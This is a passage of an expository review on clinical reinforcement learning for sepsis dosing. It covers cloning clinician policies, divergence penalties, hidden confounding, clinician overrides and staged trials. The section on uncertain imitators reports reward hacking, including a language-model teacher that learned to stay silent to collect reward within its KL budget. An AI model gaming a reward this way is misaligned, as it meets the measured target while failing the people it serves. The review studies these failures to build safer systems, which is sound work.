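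Many physicians adjusted the recommendation rather than accepting or ignoring it. When it was poor, 39 percent chose a plan one step away from it on the grid of fluids and vasopressors, compared with 26 percent of unaided physicians. These neighbouring plans were far more likely to earn the top rating than plans further away. Physicians often accepted the fluid advice and adjusted the vasopressor, which Sivaraman and colleagues say is consistent with earlier research. They call this behaviour "advice adaptation".

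More information did not help. Some physicians found it frustrating to see several conflicting options with similar confidence, and those warned against certain treatments sometimes avoided good ones. A single recommendation may have let them focus more on the patient. A display that explains every departure at length could therefore make decisions worse, even if the explanations are accurate.

### Do doctors check familiar advice less carefully?

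If doctors look hardest at advice that surprises them, they will scrutinize a policy close to usual practice less. Such a policy could cause more harm even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one policy makes 10 harmful recommendations in every 1,000, and doctors catch 8 because the advice looks strange. A policy closer to practice makes only 5, but doctors catch 1, so it causes harm in 4 cases instead of 2.

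The evidence is indirect. Seven physicians in the 2026 experiment wrote that the advice made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that disagreement with the system probably prompted physicians to reconsider. Agreement might then prompt less reconsideration, but the study did not test that because it varied the form of the advice, not its distance from usual practice.

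Its recommendations were also mostly unfamiliar. Only 8 percent of physicians' unaided decisions matched the recommended plan, about the rate expected by chance. (In the hospital records, where the choices were coarser, the system had matched clinicians' vasopressor decisions 90.5 percent of the time.) The physicians' success in correcting strange advice may therefore not carry over to advice that looks normal. There was some sign that physicians accepted even this unfamiliar advice uncritically. Seeing a recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that plan from 8 to 27 percent, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

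Earlier studies do not settle the question either. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, those studies assessed the advice on its own or measured how often clinicians accepted it, regardless of its quality. A direct test would give physicians equally harmful recommendations, some at the usual dose for such patients and some far from it, and compare how often the physicians corrected each kind.

### Reporting a departure

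Until someone runs such a test, a display should mark departures so that doctors don't have to spot them on their own. Five items are enough for each departure. The example uses the bypass patient's state from Ji and colleagues' replication, with survival intervals calculated from their counts.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The measurements that define the group, in clinical terms | Mostly normal measurements, with a slightly raised white-cell count |
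| Usual action | The most common treatment and how often clinicians gave it | 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, 161 times |
| Proposed action | The policy's treatment and how often clinicians gave it | 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 µg per kg per minute of vasopressor, 6 times |
| Similar patients | The number of recorded cases in the group | 632 |
| Evidence | Outcomes under both treatments, with intervals, and known differences between the patients | 148 of 161 survived (87 to 96%), against 6 of 6 (54 to 100%); no adjustment for differences between them |

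If the policy is stochastic, the two action rows should give probabilities under the clone and the new policy, such as 0.60 and 0.53 for no vasopressor. The evidence row should not contain the estimated value of the whole policy, because a policy that does well on average can still make bad departures from the clone. In this example, six survivors are too few to show that the proposed treatment is better.

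## Whether closeness to clinicians makes the policy safe

The case for treating closeness as a safeguard rests on four premises:

1. Recorded practice is tolerably safe.
2. The cloned policy represents that practice.
3. Small departures from it have small effects.
4. The value estimates that choose the departures are sound.

If all four premises hold, the improved policy should put patients at no greater risk than they face now. A departure from clinicians' decisions helps patients only if the value estimate behind it is right, and the other premises limit the damage when it is wrong.

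### Practice and its copy

A policy that matches practice gives patients roughly the care they would have received anyway, but part of what makes that care safe is not recorded. A doctor who starts a low dose of a vasopressor looks at the patient again within minutes and may change it, whereas the policies described here decide every four hours. Zhao adds that a recorded action may be an order that nobody carried out. Practice also changes, and the MIMIC-III records end in 2012. Weisenthal points out that imitating doctors does not help when they do not know how to treat a disease.

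Keeping a policy close to clinicians' decisions is defensible for common decisions, but the defence is weak for states in which the doctors themselves were guessing. The argument is that a policy has to be compared with current care, not perfect care, and that a hospital can refit the clone to recent records and leave a doctor in charge of every dose.

Better calibration can make the clone more representative of practice, but it does not guarantee that a policy close to the clone is also close to the clinicians. Training keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \hat\mu)$ small, where $\mu$ is the clinicians' policy and $\hat\mu$ is the clone, and the constraint keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\mu)$ small for the new policy $\pi$. Safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$, the divergence of the new policy from the clinicians. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything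 I wouldn't do*, prove that this divergence can be infinite however small the other two are. Suppose clinicians never give a certain dose and the clone gives it a probability of 0.01. The clone's own error is then only 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the clone has zero divergence from it but gives that dose to one patient in a hundred, so its divergence from the clinicians is infinite.

### What an uncertain imitator permits

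Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations that the imitator has never seen. A careful imitator is uncertain what the expert would do there, so it leaves some probability on many actions, including ones the expert would never take. A reinforcement learner can seek those actions out. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after an unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. That limit depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal, the event and the target value, and not on how safely the experts behaved. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

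They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral, in which the learner played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped its total divergence from the original model at 10 nats in one set of runs and 20 in another. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A second language model, used as a judge, preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat version 85 percent of the time.

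The same thing can happen with repeated doses. An average limit of 0.1 nats per decision allows a total of 1.8 nats over 18 windows. A policy could use almost all of that on one decision by always starting a treatment to which the clone gives a probability of 0.17. It could then continue the treatment with little further divergence, because the clone gives a high probability to continuing doses once they have started. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise considering total divergence instead of divergence per step.

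There are good reasons not to apply the theorem directly to sepsis. It describes an idealised predictor that no computer can run and a learner able to plan far ahead, whereas a sepsis policy picks from 25 doses and cannot do anything very inventive. The paper also reports that its experiment did not confirm every step of the theory. But ordinary clones are uncertain in unfamiliar states too. If a clone has seen almost no patients like the present one and gives every treatment a probability near 0.04, a policy that always chooses one particular treatment is about 3.2 nats from the clone. If clinicians would choose that treatment once in 10,000 such cases, the policy is 9.2 nats from the clinicians.

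Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers every model that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Here is how that would work with three plausible clones in the four-dose example:

| Dose | Clone A | Clone B | Clone C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.08 | 0.145 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
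| High | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.88, and the system asks a person in the remaining 12 percent of cases. If the clinicians' true policy is among the plausible models, any policy within a given distance of this reference is at least that close to the clinicians' policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute the full version, and a few clones are a safe substitute only if they cover every possibility that matters. Asking for help is at least easy in intensive care, where a doctor is already making the decision.

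### Small departures over a long stay

Mathematics partly supports the claim that small departures have small effects. If two policies are 0.01 apart in total variation in every state, at most 17 percent of patients ($1-0.99^{18}$) receive a different treatment at any point in 18 windows, and mortality cannot change by more than 17 percentage points. At 0.07, the distance of the four-dose policy with $\beta = 0.5$, the same calculation gives 73 percent, which guarantees very little. Most of those differences might be harmless changes of one dose level, but they are less likely to be harmless if they are all in the same direction.

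Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. They trained insulin policies on a reward that deliberately put too much weight on the cost of insulin, then scored them on a second reward that reflected the patients' health. One policy stayed close to the original dosing and was only a little more likely to give slightly less insulin, but glucose levels still ended up far outside the healthy range. The table gives health scores in thousands; higher is better.

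| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Original dosing policy | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no limit | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, KL penalty on choice of dose | −73.4 |
| Flawed reward, KL penalty on visited states and doses | −48.9 |
| Flawed reward, $\chi^2$ penalty on visited states and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the health reward itself | −43.4 |

Penalising changes in dosing prevented the disaster but produced no improvement. Penalising changes in how often patients reached each combination of glucose level and dose recovered most of the possible gain.

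Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the second kind of penalty. Let $r$ be the correlation between the flawed reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ over the situations that arise under the original policy $\pi_0$. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the original policy, and $\chi^2$ measures the change in visited states and actions. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 0.04$, the second term in the brackets is 0.12. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations on the flawed reward then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.1. They prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee.

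The guarantee requires a positive correlation whose size is roughly known and a count of the states that the new policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues could run their policies in the simulator, and they chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true score. A hospital would have to count states in a patient model fitted to old records.

Limiting which states a policy visits may also block real improvements, because a better treatment also takes patients to different states. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested in four small grid games whether any penalty weight would rank a truly better policy above both the cautious starting policy and one that exploited the flawed reward. With the $\chi^2$ penalty and one type of policy, such a weight existed in all ten runs of one game and in no run of the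 other three. With another type of policy, it existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of runs across the four games. In sepsis, bringing blood pressure under control unusually fast would count as a large change in visited states.

### Rare actions and fixed prohibitions

A policy can have a small average divergence from the clone and still make dangerous decisions. Suppose that in one out of every 1,000 decisions, the policy always gives a dangerous dose to which the clone assigns a probability of 0.001, and that it matches the clone everywhere else. The divergence at that decision is 6.9 nats, but the average over all decisions is only 0.007. Among 10,000 patients with ten decisions each, the policy would give 100 dangerous doses.

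A policy can also stay close to clinicians while giving a dangerous dose slightly more often in every state. Raising the dose's probability from 0.1 to 1 percent adds 0.014 nats of KL divergence per decision. Over 18 windows, the share of patients who receive it at least once rises from 2 to 17 percent. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the learner would make this change if it overestimated the dose's value by just 0.23, on a scale where 1 means certain survival.

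Some treatments should therefore be excluded regardless of their estimated benefit, such as a large volume of fluid for a patient whose lungs are already full of it. Zhao warns against expressing such exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a large enough estimated benefit can outweigh them. If survival scores +100 and death −100, the learner will accept a penalty of 10 for a forbidden dose if it estimates that the dose raises the chance of survival by more than 5 percentage points. A separate rule that removes the dose before the policy chooses prevents this trade-off.

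Mao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery*, combine the two kinds of protection. Their system keeps its policy near recorded practice during training, blocks doses that break clinical guidelines and can withhold advice when its confidence is low. They report no rule violations in retrospective tests, as expected if the block works. But such a block depends on the patient's record, so it cannot stop a drug the patient is allergic to if nobody entered the allergy.

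### Hidden confounding

The weakest premise is that the value estimates are sound. More records reduce the errors caused by small samples but not those caused by hidden confounding.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with identical records, 200 have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that doctors can see but the records omit. Doctors give a vasopressor to 80 percent of the patients with mottled skin and 10 percent of the others. The drug cuts mortality from 50 to 30 percent among patients with mottled skin and leaves it at 10 percent among the others.

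| Patients | Treatment | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | Vasopressor | 160 | 48 |
| Mottled skin | None | 40 | 20 |
| Normal skin | Vasopressor | 80 | 8 |
| Normal skin | None | 720 | 72 |

A learner without data on patients' skin estimates that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death, because 56 of 240 treated patients died (23 percent), compared with 92 of 760 untreated ones (12 percent). In fact, the drug harms nobody and saves many. A million records with the same proportions would produce the same estimate.

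The next table shows the results of the learner improving the cloned policy, with a reward of 1 for survival. The predicted deaths are what off-policy evaluation would estimate from these records.

| Policy | Share given the drug | Predicted deaths per 1,000 | Actual deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, who see the skin | 24% | 148 | 148 |
| Clone | 24% | 148 | 170 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 20% | 144 | 172 |
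| Penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 9% | 132 | 176 |
| No restriction | 0% | 121 | 180 |

As the penalty for departing from clinicians' decisions gets lighter, predicted outcomes improve while actual outcomes get worse. A heavy penalty limits how much the error changes the policy, but no penalty weight reverses the error. The guarantee for limits on visited states also fails, because the estimated values rank the two options in the wrong order.

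Most of the harm comes from cloning, before any reinforcement learning. The clone gives the drug to as many patients as the doctors do, but to the wrong ones, and 22 more patients die. It would still appear perfectly calibrated on every check that uses the recorded states.

The best reply is that a doctor will still see the patient's skin. If doctors treat the system's output as advice and still give the drug to patients with mottled skin, most of the harm disappears. Safety then depends on doctors being willing to disagree with the system.

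Weisenthal stresses that the records cannot rule out a confounder of this kind. In a small test, Li and colleagues showed three intensive-care consultants ten patients' records from MIMIC-III and asked for doses, with a range of uncertainty. In 13 percent of cases, the recorded fluid dose lay outside all three consultants' ranges. Li and colleagues suggest that something outside the data may explain such doses.

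### What closeness gives up

A policy kept close to clinicians' decisions also repeats their mistakes. Suppose a treatment would cut mortality in some state from 40 to 20 percent, the learner has estimated this correctly, and clinicians give the treatment to 2 percent of patients. With $\beta = 0.5$, the improved policy gives it to 3 percent. That saves about 2 more lives per 1,000 patients than the clinicians do, while giving it to everyone would save 196 more.

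Researchers could adopt the policy, refit the clone to the new records and repeat. The odds of a patient receiving the treatment would rise by 50 percent each round, and it would take ten rounds for half the patients to receive it. A randomised trial with about 80 patients in each arm would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that large.

### Standardising practice or testing something bolder

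Researchers disagree about how to proceed. Matsson and colleagues favour making doctors' common choices standard before turning to reinforcement learning. If the recorded state contains everything that matters, differences in how doctors treat similar patients reflect habit, and removing those differences should do little harm. A readable clone also lets doctors judge whether an important variable is missing. Matsson and colleagues do not promise that such policies beat current practice, and they state that the evaluation assumes no unmeasured confounding.

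The argument depends heavily on that assumption. In the mottled-skin example, the most common treatment is no vasopressor. Making it standard would cause 180 deaths per 1,000, as many as the unrestricted learner's policy would. It would remove the variation among doctors that looked like habit but was the part of their practice that saved lives.

Other researchers prefer to find a promising departure from clinicians' practice and test it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of those patients, while doctors started it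 in 31 percent. It would also have started the drug at a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 versus 0.37 µg per kg per minute). Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The study, known as OVISS, is retrospective. Its data did not include the source of infection, laboratory cultures or the time taken to bring the source under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues took confounding seriously and ran several checks, including one on an outcome that the drug could not plausibly affect (whether death fell in an odd or even time block). They also calculated E-values, which say how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

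$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The odds ratio here is 0.81, so the inverted risk ratio is about $1/\sqrt{0.81}$, or 1.11. A factor that made both the treatment and the outcome 1.46 times as likely could account for the whole association. If the odds ratio were 0.91, the weak end of the interval, 1.27 times would be enough. In the example, mottled skin makes treatment eight times as likely and death without the drug five times as likely.

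The direction of the bias is harder to guess. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes higher mortality among patients who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine or lactate levels, and attributes it to how ill they were when the drug was started. Such confounding would make vasopressin look worse than it is, so OVISS might understate the benefit. But doctors who have decided to limit a dying patient's treatment will not add a second drug, which would make vasopressin look better than it is.

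Randomised evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that 35.4 percent of patients on vasopressin in the VASST trial died within 28 days, compared with 39.3 percent on norepinephrine alone, a difference that chance could explain. Less severely ill subgroups appeared to benefit. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, cite a pooled relative risk of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) and call the benefit in OVISS larger than expected. They also criticise the reward, which subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so twenty reductions could offset a death. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these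 decisions better than clinicians.

A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho addresses the underlying medical question of when to add vasopressin, without a learned policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes the design. Hospitals alternate between adding vasopressin when other vasopressors reach 0.1 µg per kg per minute and adding it when they reach 0.4. Doctors may depart from the strategy for any patient, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. If the difference seen in VASST is real, confirming it would take about 2,400 patients in each arm of an ordinary trial, which is a reason to enrol every eligible patient in a group of hospitals.

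The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Researchers need to keep a policy close to practice when old records are their only evidence. A trial removes that need, provided doctors consider both arms acceptable. Researchers can therefore use the records to find departures worth testing. Standardising is the better option where a trial is impractical and doctors are confident that the records contain the information they act on.

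### A trial of insulin dosing

Few learned treatment policies have been used to treat patients. A PubMed search finds no published trial of one for sepsis, and recent work such as *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) still relies on past records.

Insulin dosing has gone further. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system on 12,981 hospital patients. It learned from a model of how patients' glucose responds, while another term in its objective penalised differences from clinicians' doses. They then tested it in stages:

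- On past cases, its doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average. The figure was 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
- At a second hospital, experts who did not know which plan was which preferred the system's plan to the treating physician's in about 65 percent of cases.
- On live wards, physicians reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5 percent.
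- Finally, 16 patients received its doses for up to five days. A physician confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject them, and physicians adopted 90.2 percent.

Average glucose in the last stage fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre. The share of time spent below 3.9 mmol per litre hardly changed, from 1.2 percent on the first day to 1.3 percent on the last, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

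The trial had no control group. All the patients ate standard hospital meals and had their glucose measured seven times a day, which might have improved their control anyway. Wang and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that glucose falls by 2.5 mmol per litre when clinicians adjust the insulin, and they observed the same fall with the system. Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. None had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 17 percent. Physicians rejected about a tenth of the doses, so the results reflect both the system and its supervisors. The trial also didn't test whether the penalty for departing from clinicians helped, because no patient received doses from a version without it.

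Sepsis would be harder. Insulin changes blood glucose within hours, so a finger-prick test can soon show a bad dose, whereas a bad fluid decision may contribute to a death days later.

### From silent running to a controlled trial

Zhao recommends a gradual progression towards a trial. For a sepsis policy, the steps could look like this:

1. *Replay and simulation.* Run the policy on held-out records and simulated patients, and have specialists dose the same cases. In the test by Li and colleagues, 23 percent of the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses fell outside all three consultants' ranges. The figure was 3 percent for their own policy, which they had kept near clinicians' decisions.
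2. *External validation.* Repeat the checks at other hospitals and on later years, without retuning the policy.
3. *Silent running.* Connect the system to live data and store its recommendations where no doctor treating the patients can see them. This exposes late laboratory results, missing values and attempts to choose prohibited doses. It cannot show whether the advice helps, because nobody receives it.
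4. *Limited decision support.* Show the advice for a narrow group of patients, and require a doctor to confirm every dose.
5. *Controlled trial.* Assign patients or wards at random to care with or without the advice. Count every patient in the group they were assigned to, including those whose doctors overruled the system.

The closer a policy is to clinicians' decisions, the more patients a trial needs to detect its effect. Suppose a policy changes treatment for 7 patients in 100 and cuts their mortality from 15 to 5 percent. Overall mortality falls by only 0.7 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 40,000 patients in each arm. If the trial randomises only the patients for whom the policy and the doctor disagree, it needs about 140 in each arm, which means screening about 4,000.

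Zhao also asks studies to specify when clinicians can override the system and how researchers will analyse the overrides. Clinicians' reasons for overriding are worth recording in a form that researchers can count. If doctors keep writing "mottled skin" when they reject advice to withhold a vasopressor, they have identified a hidden confounder, and the hospital can start recording skin mottling. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the advice has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it.

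Zhao recommends monitoring treatments, outcomes by patient group, overrides and data quality after launch, and reviewing or withdrawing the policy if any of them changes materially. Policies built on a clone are also open to their own kind of drift. Once doctors follow the advice, new records contain the policy's choices, and a clone refitted to those records will include them in its estimate of normal practice. The hospital should therefore keep the original clone and continue measuring distance from it. Otherwise each new version could stay within the allowed distance of the latest clone while treatment moved steadily away from what doctors had chosen unaided.
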